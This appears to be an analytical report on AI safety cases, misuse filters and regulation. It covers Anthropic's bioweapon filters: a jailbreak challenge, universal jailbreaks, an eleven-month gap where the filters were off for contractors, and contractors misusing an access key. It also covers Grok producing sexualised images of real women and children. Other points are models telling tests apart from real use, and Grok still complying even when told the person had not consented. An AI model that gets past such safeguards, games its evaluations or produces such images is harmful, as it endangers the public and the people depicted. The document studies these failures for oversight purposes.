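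Small errors in measured effort can also make the case fail. Suppose the unprotected assistant's success rate rises steadily from 6% at three months to 11% at six. If the safeguards delayed persistent novices by about five days less than the red team's results implied, the novices' chance of success would rise from 6% to just over 6.25%, and the case would fail. The case is this fragile because it passes by only 50 units. If the protected assistant added 20 units instead of 200, the case would still pass with this error, the five extra attempts and the 5% gap combined.

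The tested safeguards differ from the real ones only in when updates run. In the product, updates close newly found weaknesses every 24 hours. In the test, they also run whenever a tester has obtained three answers, so a tester gets at most three answers from each weakness. Clymer and colleagues call this change conservative because experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. However, the change appears to make the safeguards stronger in the test than in the product. If a real novice could use 30 answers in a day, the test would understate the value of one weakness to them by a factor of ten.

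The last premise is that the model's good behaviour in tests isn't merely a result of recognising that it is being tested. Clymer and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, and that current models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. The first argument still seems good for this kind of misuse. The second is now weaker, because Bengio and colleagues have reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A developer could partly check the premise by comparing the model's answers in tests with its answers in ordinary traffic.

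### Design decisions before the filters

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue more generally that AI researchers have borrowed safety cases from aviation and nuclear power but left out much of what makes them useful. In those industries, engineers develop a safety case from the first design decisions until the system leaves service. AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that its developer could not find serious problems with it. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and that tests are only one step in showing this.

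*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommended safety cases partly because other safety-critical industries already rely on them. If AI developers leave out the practices those industries consider essential, the industries' experience is a weak reason to expect safety cases to work for AI. Even if developers kept those practices, it would not be a very strong reason, because there is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

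The criticism applies only partly to the misuse example. Clymer and colleagues cover the period after release in detail and describe a safety case as an ongoing process. But they begin with a model that already has a dangerous ability and ask how to keep people from accessing it. Feakins and colleagues would first ask whether the developer could have removed the hazard during training. Clymer and colleagues mention removing dangerous material from the training data, but consider it an open question how well this works, because much of the same knowledge has legitimate uses.

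The invented numbers show what this earlier step could be worth. Suppose that filtering the training data halved the added harm, to 1,000 units without safeguards and 100 with them. With 5% of attempts going through the open channel, the increase would be

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 145 units,

which is well within the limit. The case would pass until nearly 17% of attempts were unfiltered, compared with 2.8% before, because a change to the model itself works on every channel. A team that begins its safety case just before release will find retraining the model very expensive, which is the position Kelly warned about with his "apologetic safety case".

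Feakins and colleagues offer their own outline, which covers two hazards, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. It lists controls for each during development, at release and afterwards. They don't estimate how much risk each control removes, so a developer using only this outline couldn't tell an increase of 200 from one of 290. The outline would work better alongside an uplift model than in place of one. Feakins and colleagues accept that the existing AI safety cases use rigorous tests that could form part of a wider evaluation.

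In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues had earlier proposed a safety case structure for the whole system. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness, combines technical and social evidence, and follows established safety practice. At the top is an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. An argument about the complete system and its setting supports it, and arguments about the individual AI models come below that. Habli co-wrote both papers, and most of the authors work at the University of York, so the papers' agreement isn't independent confirmation.

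One example traces a hazard to hospital patients back to the training of an AI model. A sudden large change in the dose of one drug for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can seriously harm a patient. The model recommended such changes in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made them in 3% of the same cases. The engineers retrained the model with a penalty for sudden changes, and the rate fell to 8%. They knew what to penalise because they had started from how the drug harms patients.

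Starting from the setting is much harder for misuse of a general chatbot, because the developer doesn't know who will use it or for what. Habli and colleagues accept that some capabilities are worrying in any setting and that assurance about capabilities is essential. They treat technical safeguards as one of several kinds of control, so the safety case by Clymer and colleagues could serve as the part about the model in a larger argument. That argument would also have to cover controls outside the product, such as checks by companies that sell dangerous materials.

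### What a customer can reuse

Many companies build products on another developer's model, and would like to use its safety case as a component of their own. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tested whether this works. Over 12 weeks they played the staff of RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work beside people. RobotCorp wanted Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of its software, and needed to know whether the model might secretly work against the company. Google DeepMind had published a safety case on that risk, but RobotCorp could not rely on it, for three reasons:

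- It covered use inside Google, with Google's own people and systems watching the model.
- It ruled out only severe harm, which the reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.
- Its authors and later reviewers had found objections that nobody had resolved.

The first reason matters most for filters. A customer buys the model but not the supervision around it. In the hypothetical misuse case, the business partner running the old version might read that the developer's assistant adds only 200 units of harm, without realising that this figure assumes filters the partner's channel doesn't have.

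RobotCorp's team ended up designing new controls, and changed the decision from whether to deploy the model to whether to keep investing in the controls. A small company might not have the resources to do the same. Barrett and colleagues found that AI developers do not currently supply safety cases their customers can use in this way, and recommend that they do. Each should state the conditions under which its claim holds, the model's known failure modes, and the exact version tested. Suppliers of safety-related car parts already state their assumptions of use under ISO 26262.

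This is good advice, and a developer could state the conditions with little effort. The trial is modest evidence, since it used one published case and an imaginary company. A developer also can't foresee every customer's setting, so the customer would still have to check that the conditions hold in its own product.

### Greenblatt's doubts and the replies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he proposes a report containing all the significant evidence about a company's catastrophic risks, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and risks that the evidence can't rule out. Experts with no financial interest in the company would review the report and anything the company removed before publication.

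His main worry resembles Leveson's objection to safety cases, that people who set out to argue for safety will stop looking for danger. He adds that an AI company would very probably carry on even if it couldn't make a good safety case, so its staff would be under pressure to produce a flattering one. He had already argued in *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* that some people in AI safety wrongly expect companies to behave very differently when they can't demonstrate safety.

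The invented case shows how easily that pressure could change the result. With the unfiltered channel, the increase was 290 units and the case failed. If the experts lower their estimate of yearly attempts from 100 to 86, every figure falls by 14%, the increase becomes 249, and the case passes, yet nobody can say for certain that 86 is wrong. The developer could reduce this temptation by fixing the experts' estimates before the red team starts and by publishing the result for a range of estimates instead of one.

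Greenblatt also considers an argument for demanding safety cases, which is that the burden of proof should be on developers, and that they can hide evidence of danger or avoid looking for it. Their silence helps them when the public debate is about whether anyone has found compelling evidence of risk, but would count against them if they had to show that their products were safe. He agrees about the burden of proof, but expects that demanding safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their faults wouldn't be enough to stop a release.

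One reader of his proposal doubted that renaming a document would make its writers any more willing to discuss extreme dangers. Feakins and colleagues respond that he is describing safety cases done badly, and that engineers who do them properly collect evidence about risk throughout development. But the Nimrod safety case came from an industry with long experience of the method, so knowing how to do it properly offers limited protection.

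In his reply to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a survey of researchers' views, Clymer expects safety cases to help mostly by making researchers think more clearly. He says that writing them has helped him notice problems too rare to appear in tests. He thinks companies could already give high assurance against misuse by novices, citing Anthropic's filters, but not against extinction-level threats from far more capable systems for at least five years. He still prefers risk reports for now, because safety cases take more work and create a stricter barrier to AI development, which makes it harder to win political support for them.

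The two proposals are compatible. Greenblatt suggests developers might include a safety case in the risk report, where outside reviewers could criticise it. For the hypothetical assistant, the report would then disclose the unfiltered channel and the experts' original estimate of 100 attempts, and reviewers could ask why it had changed to 86.

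## Anthropic's filters against weapons misuse, 2025 to 2026

In the invented safety case, one unfiltered channel carrying 5% of attempts was enough to make the argument fail. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a real unfiltered channel for eleven months. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on the conversations that about 50,000 outside workers had with its models. Anthropic has published both its original argument for the filters and an account of this failure.

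### A standard of "significant obstacles"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in 2023, is a voluntary framework that requires stronger safeguards as models gain more dangerous abilities. When the company launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not yet rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic therefore applied the policy's stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections as a precaution.

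The policy called for measures that would "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as requiring the company to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help someone obtain and use such a weapon, and to put "significant obstacles" on those paths. Anthropic considered stricter readings that would require it to guard every path or stop every attempt, but rejected them partly because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefit.

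Anthropic also declined to set a numerical limit on risk like the one the imaginary developer sets in the worked safety case, because it had no solid real-world statistics to base one on. This is reasonable, since much of the imaginary developer's figure came from expert opinion. But no test result would clearly fail a standard of "significant obstacles", and Anthropic decided what the standard meant as well as having to meet it.

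The threat model covers only attackers who need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. Getting those answers requires a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a subject without making the answers much worse. Anthropic worried most about someone posting such a technique publicly online, because this was already common with models that had no filters.

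Even with its safeguards, Anthropic expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on up to one day in every five to ten. That frequency may be tolerable if the threat model is right, because anyone working on a weapon for several weeks would keep losing access, but it would be far too high if one afternoon of answers were enough. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against short uses, and left them out of its main analysis because it thought they were less likely to lead to a weapon.

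### The layers

Anthropic had already trained Claude to refuse harmful requests. It added several further controls:

- real-time filters, which are language models that read requests and answers and block dangerous material
- offline monitoring, in which more powerful models search past conversations for signs of a jailbreak
- manual vetting of customers with a legitimate need for unfiltered access
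- a bug bounty of $1,500 to $26,000 for anyone who reports a universal jailbreak
- outside firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen passwords
- a rapid response process for repairing weaknesses

Only the refusal training and the real-time filters stop a dangerous answer from reaching an ordinary user. Most of the other measures help the company detect failures in those two. Offline monitoring works only if the company keeps a record of the conversation, and the bounty works only if the person who finds a weakness chooses Anthropic's reward over another buyer's offer. The top reward comes to $520 an hour for 50 hours of work. Anthropic said it would watch for buyers who paid more.

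Anthropic tested its rapid response on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. It trained a filter on variations of the older half of the attacks, and the success rate of the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, though releasing it could take days. The new filter also blocked more harmless requests, including 21.5% of one set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. These results support the claim that Anthropic can repair a weakness quickly once it knows about it, but the test did not measure how long a weakness goes unnoticed.

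### Four people out of 339

Anthropic's best evidence of how much effort it takes to get past its filters came from a public challenge. Anthropic invited people to get past an earlier version of the filters and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and told them whether each answer was good enough. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four answered all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50.

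Four of the 339 participants succeeded, or about 1.2%. This rate doesn't measure a determined attacker's chance of success, because participants could stop whenever they liked and nobody knows how many of the other 335 lost interest. The hours participants spent are more informative, although they cover only the people who succeeded. In one respect the challenge was easier than a real attack, because a novice building a weapon has no grader to confirm when an answer is right. On the sixth question, participants needed at least 40 rounds of that feedback.

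The answers participants obtained were also less detailed than those from a model without safeguards. Anthropic scored each answer by how many expected details it contained. Across the eight questions, the average scores for successful jailbroken answers added up to 38.7 points, about 69% of the unprotected model's 55.95. Anthropic describes the unprotected model's scores as "consistently much higher", but on one question the jailbroken answers scored slightly better, at 4.8 against 4.4. Anthropic also notes that participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, so they might have obtained more detail if they had kept trying.

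Anthropic ran a small trial to test whether a jailbreak would help novices plan how to acquire a virus. It divided 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience into three groups of eight. One group had only the internet, another had an unprotected model, and the third had a protected model with a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would be as unhelpful.

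Anthropic never put the filters it released through the public challenge, which is the biggest gap in this evidence. They were smaller models, tuned to block fewer harmless requests. Either change could make them easier to get past, and the company wrote that there was "no guarantee" they would be as robust. The questions an attacker needs answered might also get past the filters more easily than the eight in the challenge, and attackers would gain experience with this kind of defence.

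To narrow the gap, Anthropic ran known attacks against the filters it was about to release. The filters blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 test prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to biology questions. On a second set of attacks, from an earlier bug bounty, they blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. These results are reassuring about old attacks, but no stored set of attacks can measure how long people take to find new ones, which is what the 50 hours measured.

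Together, the tests are good evidence that in spring 2025 the filters made the path to misuse that Anthropic considered most likely much harder. They are much weaker evidence of how much harder the filters made it in the version customers used.

### Results from outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute measured a 40-fold rise in expert effort between two models, which is consistent with Anthropic's tests. The result is more credible because the Institute is a government body that doesn't sell either model. But the effort an attack takes depends on the starting point, since forty times ten minutes is less than seven hours, whereas forty times one working day is about two months of work. The Institute got past every system it tested, so the improvement is only in the effort an attack requires.

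According to the commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Institute has been much better than Anthropic's other sources at finding new jailbreaks in the company's filters. In 2025 Anthropic had argued that it would notice dangerous jailbreaks through its bug bounty, threat intelligence and continuing red-teaming. If government testers find jailbreaks that these channels miss, a month without bug bounty reports is weaker evidence that none exist. Other skilled attackers might also find them and would have no reason to report them.

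In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). This evidence from real use supports the premise that some people do try, but it can't show how many other attempts succeeded, especially through routes that weren't monitored.

### Eleven months without the filters

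Anthropic pays outside firms for people to talk to its models and judge the answers, and uses their feedback to train and test the models. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the blocking filters had not run on any traffic through the platforms these people used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the new safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating answers.

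The cause was a software setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and monitoring, which were supposed to be separate layers. When a filter flagged a message, nothing blocked the message, recorded the alert or passed it to a reviewer.

Ordinary review could not have found the gap either, because it received nothing from these platforms. The Next Web does not report how Anthropic discovered it. In April 2026, an outside tip exposed a different failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and use models outside their assigned work. These included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was available this way for about two weeks without blocking filters for biology.

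Anthropic contained that second incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the models' parameters or reached customer data. But the route had been open for several weeks, so nearly all of the exposure came before the response began. The hypothetical developer in the worked safety case promised to correct any problem within a month. Anthropic easily met that deadline if the month starts when the developer discovers the problem, but the larger gap overran it by ten months if the month starts when the safeguards stop working.

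### What the transcripts showed

The platforms had kept the raw transcripts, so Anthropic could review them later. It used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to look for harmful biological content in every message people sent during the eleven months.

| Source of the transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | Not reported |
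| Deliberate red-teaming by contractors and others | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, though a few conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

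That conclusion is probably right. Few people want to build a biological weapon, and one of them would have had to take this work and realise that the filters were off. But the review is weaker evidence for it than the figures make it seem. The Next Web reports a footnote in which Anthropic says that a threat actor could probably have got hired at one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red-teamers write dangerous requests as part of their job, so a malicious request would be hardest to spot in their transcripts, and staff read only 30 of those 378. Finding nothing in a random sample of 30 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 35 malicious transcripts in the whole set.

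The conversations' brevity is also limited reassurance, because Anthropic's threat model concerns someone who gets help over weeks or months, and a contractor could have done that through many short conversations. A more informative review would combine all of each person's requests over the eleven months and look for a pattern. It would also look for requests that seem harmless individually, which the 2025 report had listed as a possible but unlikely route to a weapon.

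### Where the 2025 argument failed

The gap contradicts what the 2025 report claimed about the people for whom the filters were not running. It is consistent with the test results, because getting past the filters may still have taken a skilled person about 50 hours wherever they were running.

Anthropic had written that it manually vetted the users it exempted from the filters, checking whether their organisations were legitimate and how they protected their access. It also relied on monitoring those users' behaviour. The outside firms vetted the contractors, and many of these firms had no screening that could stop even the least-resourced attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Nobody monitored the contractors' use for biological misuse. An attacker could therefore have sought unfiltered access by applying for a contractor job, rather than spending perhaps 50 hours looking for a jailbreak.

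A footnote in the report also describes periods when the filters might be down as similar to having a universal jailbreak available, "although worse", and says that the company expected such periods to be rare. The filters on the contractor platforms were off every day for eleven months.

The policy covered versions with reduced safeguards for trusted users, and required other controls that gave equivalent assurance. Screening by a vendor, without monitoring, didn't give that assurance. A defender of the 2025 argument could point out that the policy's red-teaming test concerned "generally accessible systems", and that members of the public couldn't log in to a contractor platform. On that reading, the product Anthropic sold met the red-teaming standard throughout, but the requirement for trusted-user versions still applied.

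Anthropic had said it would keep an inventory of its models across "different surfaces", meaning the products and routes through which people reach them, and test whether the safeguards worked consistently on each. This check should have caught the problem, since one prohibited request sent through a contractor account would have shown that nothing was blocking it. But the tests could cover only the routes listed in the inventory, and Anthropic now says its February 2026 risk assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

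Knowing what share of Claude's traffic the 133 million exchanges represented would give the coverage figure needed alongside the effectiveness results. But that figure, as an average, would understate the danger from anyone who knew about the gap. As thezvi remarks, a person who claims to have beaten the filters may well have avoided them rather than defeated them.

### The change from "very low" to "low"

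The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It listed manual vetting of users with exemptions among the protections supporting this rating, but the gap was open at the time. In August the company retroactively raised its February rating to "low". It also rated the August risk "low", even though it had closed the gap, because discovering the gap had made the company think similar problems were more likely to exist.

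That is good reasoning, because a team that finds a hidden fault should become less confident in the method that missed it, as well as in the faulty part. The rating is harder to interpret. thezvi doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, so a reader can't tell whether the change means the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold. Anthropic could have given a rough range and said how much of the increase came from problems it hasn't found.

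The August report also raised the rating for misalignment, the risk that a model itself acts in harmful ways, from very low to low. That increase had a different cause, recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Most press coverage led with the change in the misalignment rating.

### What METR reviewed

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting in 2026. None of them covered the weapons filters.

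METR's March review (2026) covered a separate report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and METR saw an unredacted version. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February Risk Report on the danger that AI could greatly speed up research and development. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a confidential supplement from Anthropic with an internal review and some monitoring results.

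The October review had the narrowest basis. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. The reviewers expect different terms for future reviews.

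These reviews can show whether an argument follows from the evidence Anthropic presents, but they are much less able to find gaps in that evidence that Anthropic doesn't know about. The February section on biological weapons didn't mention the contractor platforms. To find them, a reviewer would have had to ask for a list of every route to the models and then test some of them, which required access to the system as well as the document, as it did with the Nimrod.

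Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, to request an external review of a Risk Report. The trust had not requested one for the August report. According to Anthropic, a July change lets different reviewers take different sections, as long as at least one reviewer evaluates each part of the unredacted report. Such a review would have to include the weapons section.

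The July change also reduced how widely the company must share the unredacted report internally, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. This may protect sensitive material, but it may also exclude the employees who work on the contractor platforms, who are the most likely to notice if a report omits those platforms.

### What developers must report by law

Anthropic volunteered much of this information and says it did so partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. Two sets of rules now require some reporting about safeguards, but it is unclear whether either would have forced the company to tell the public about this one.

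The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Anthropic has signed it. Developers that sign must send the EU's AI Office a report before releasing any of the most capable models. The report describes the safeguards and their limitations, explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and lists foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that explanation. The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation.

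Learning that 50,000 people had unfiltered access looks like such a reason. Anthropic could reply that the risk was still low, so the explanation still held. Either way, the discussion would be between the company and the AI Office, because the code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce the risk.

California's SB 53, a binding law in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and use outside evaluators to check whether the safeguards work. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Anthropic does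 not design its Risk Reports to satisfy every legal requirement, and it handles these duties in separate documents.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers events that have already caused harm and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. A filter that was off for eleven months without any known injury would probably not qualify. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The February rating may well fall under that exception, since the people who wrote it apparently did not know about the gap.

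This threshold for incidents is too high for regulators to learn much about controls. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they would learn too little, and too late, from crashes alone. A similar duty for AI could require a developer to tell the regulator whenever a safeguard named in its published framework had been off for more than, say, a week on any route to the model, whether or not anyone had misused it. Developers would then have a reason to measure how much traffic their filters don't examine. Neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires developers to report that figure.

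## Grok's image restrictions: technical fixes under a legal duty to assess risk

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to undress women and children in ordinary photographs, often in replies that anyone could see. X restricted the feature within weeks, but the European Commission still opened an investigation twelve days after the main restriction. The law required X to assess the risks of a feature like this before releasing it, and restricting it afterwards is not evidence that X had done so.

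### How the images spread

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok and bought X in March 2025. X has offered Grok in various forms since 2024, including as an image generator, according to *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), by the British technology-law society SCL. In late December 2025, X made it much easier to edit photos posted by other people.

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It classified a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X in the 11 days from 29 December. About 65% of the sample were sexualised images, which suggests a total of about three million. In 101 of the sampled images, the sexualised person appeared to be a child, which suggests a total of about 23,000.

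Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The data don't support a minimum that high, because sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The group that made the estimate also judged the images by appearance, without applying a legal definition. It counted photorealistic pictures of people in swimwear as sexualised and didn't examine users' requests, so the three million images it counted as sexualised may include some of invented people or people who consented.

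The non-profit AI Forensics ran a smaller study, analysing 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Just over half of the images it examined showed people in minimal clothing, and about 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger. The two groups defined such images differently, but both found that they made up a large share of Grok's output.

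Musk said in mid-January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. His statement, even if correct, does not contradict the counts, because an image can sexualise a child without showing the child naked.

### The restrictions and the tests that followed

X first placed responsibility on users. Its safety account warned that anyone making illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X then restricted the tool in two steps.

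| Date | Restriction | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | Only paying subscribers could get images from the Grok account on X | Subscribers could still make them, and other users could turn to X's editing button or the separate Grok app and website |
| 14 January 2026 | The Grok account stopped editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users; X also blocked the generation of such images where they are illegal | The separate Grok service, and places where the images are legal |

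The first restriction limited who could use the tool and made users easier to trace through their payments, but it didn't change what Grok would produce. The second changed the output. X promised that Grok would stop "undressing" real people in jurisdictions where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Protection therefore depended on where the user was, although the person in the photograph might live somewhere else.

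The Guardian reported in the same week that the standalone version of Grok would still turn photographs of clothed women into sexualised videos, and that its reporters could post the results on X. Reuters then ran a more systematic test, in which nine reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, all clothed. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month. It did this even when users said that the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

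The success rate fell from 82% to 67% between the two rounds, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. The reporters also chose their own requests, so neither figure measures how often the safeguards fail in ordinary use. Three rival chatbots refused the same requests, which shows that better safeguards were available. Reuters also noted that Grok's public account was producing fewer such images than before. The January restriction therefore seems to have reduced the harm on the public account, where it was most visible, but the chatbot itself would still make the images.

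In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform. A filter on new requests does not remove images already stored, so the investigation is evidence about a different control, which is finding and deleting those images.

### What the two laws require

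The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on "very large online platforms" such as X, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise from their service and "related systems", or from how people use them. These risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to fundamental rights, public debate, minors and people's well-being. Platforms must do this at least once a year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

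Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks identified. For example, a platform can change a feature's design, test its algorithms or improve its moderation. Platforms must keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years so the Commission can ask for them.

The UK's Online Safety Act has a similar pair of duties. Services where users share content must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk of illegal content, and must assess any significant change to their design before making it. They must then take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, and remove such material quickly. The assessment duty took effect on 16 March 2025, nine months before the surge in images, according to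 *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

A platform can therefore break the law by installing a weak filter after assessing a risk thoroughly, or by installing a strong filter without assessing the risk at all. The European Commission separated these two failures in its preliminary findings against Meta, issued on 3 December 2026, about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) has separate headings for "insufficient assessment" and "weak mitigation measures". Under the first, the Commission objects that Meta did not properly assess how likely and how severe the scams were. Under the second, it objects that Meta failed to detect the fake accounts behind them. Meta can still respond to both objections.

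### What a later fix can show

If X's January restriction had worked perfectly on every route, that would be strong evidence that X was protecting people from 14 January onwards, but very little evidence about the weeks before. To judge those weeks, a regulator needs a dated assessment, the names of the people who approved it, and any tests that X ran before release. Canadian departments must publish an impact assessment before they use an automated decision system, but outsiders have no comparable assessment for the launch of Grok's editing feature.

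A quick fix can count against a company. X introduced the main restriction about two weeks after the surge began, so the engineering was evidently not very difficult. If an assessment in November had identified the hazard, X could probably have released the feature with the restriction in place. This is partly hindsight, since engineers know much better what to block after seeing how people misuse a feature. But websites that undress people in photographs had existed for years, and Grok had been generating images on X since 2024, so this was not an obscure misuse.

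An assessment before release wouldn't necessarily have protected anyone. Vergnolle, who has studied X's three annual reports under the Digital Services Act, quotes one that calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classifies its spread as a "low risk item" because controls were in place. X might have rated the editing feature low risk too if it had used the same method.

She also found that none of the three reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. This suggests that X's routine method left Grok out altogether, much as Anthropic's risk assessment left out the contractor platforms. An annual report written before the editing feature existed could not have assessed it, however, and the reports alone don't show whether X carried out a separate assessment for the launch. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related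 system. X could reply that xAI is a separate company with its own product, but this argument is weak for the Grok account that answers users on X and stronger for the standalone website.

Her other evidence is less direct. She cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which would help explain a poor assessment if true. She also cites a lawsuit alleging that xAI failed to install guardrails that are standard in the industry, but a court has yet to decide that claim.

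### The app, the website and the separate Grok service

People could reach Grok's image tools through its public account on X, inside X's app and website, or through a standalone Grok app and website. The route makes little difference to a victim, but both X's restrictions and the British rules varied by route.

On 3 February 2026, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside the scope of its investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. The Online Safety Act mainly regulates services where users encounter one another's content. It often doesn't cover a conversation between one person and a chatbot, so Ofcom can't investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains.

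For example, if a man makes an intimate image of a colleague on the standalone website and posts it on X, X's duties cover the post. If he emails the image to friends instead, X's duties don't apply, although he may have committed a crime. If users moved from X to the standalone website, the number of illegal images that Ofcom can hold X responsible for could therefore fall while the number of victims stayed the same, and an assessment that covered only X would show an improvement.

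A sensible assessment would start with the photograph and trace every way someone could alter it and share the result. That would be difficult here because these routes are split between two companies and fall under several laws.

### The investigations up to December 2026

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X replied in time, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation three days later. On 26 January, the European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok's functions in the EU.

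| | European Commission | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the assessment | Did X assess Grok's risks, and send the Commission a report, before the rollout? | Was X's assessment suitable and sufficient, and did X update it before significant changes? |
| Question about the controls | Were they reasonable, proportionate and effective? | Did X take proportionate steps to prevent illegal images and remove them quickly? |
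| Decision on Grok by early December 2026 | None | None |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

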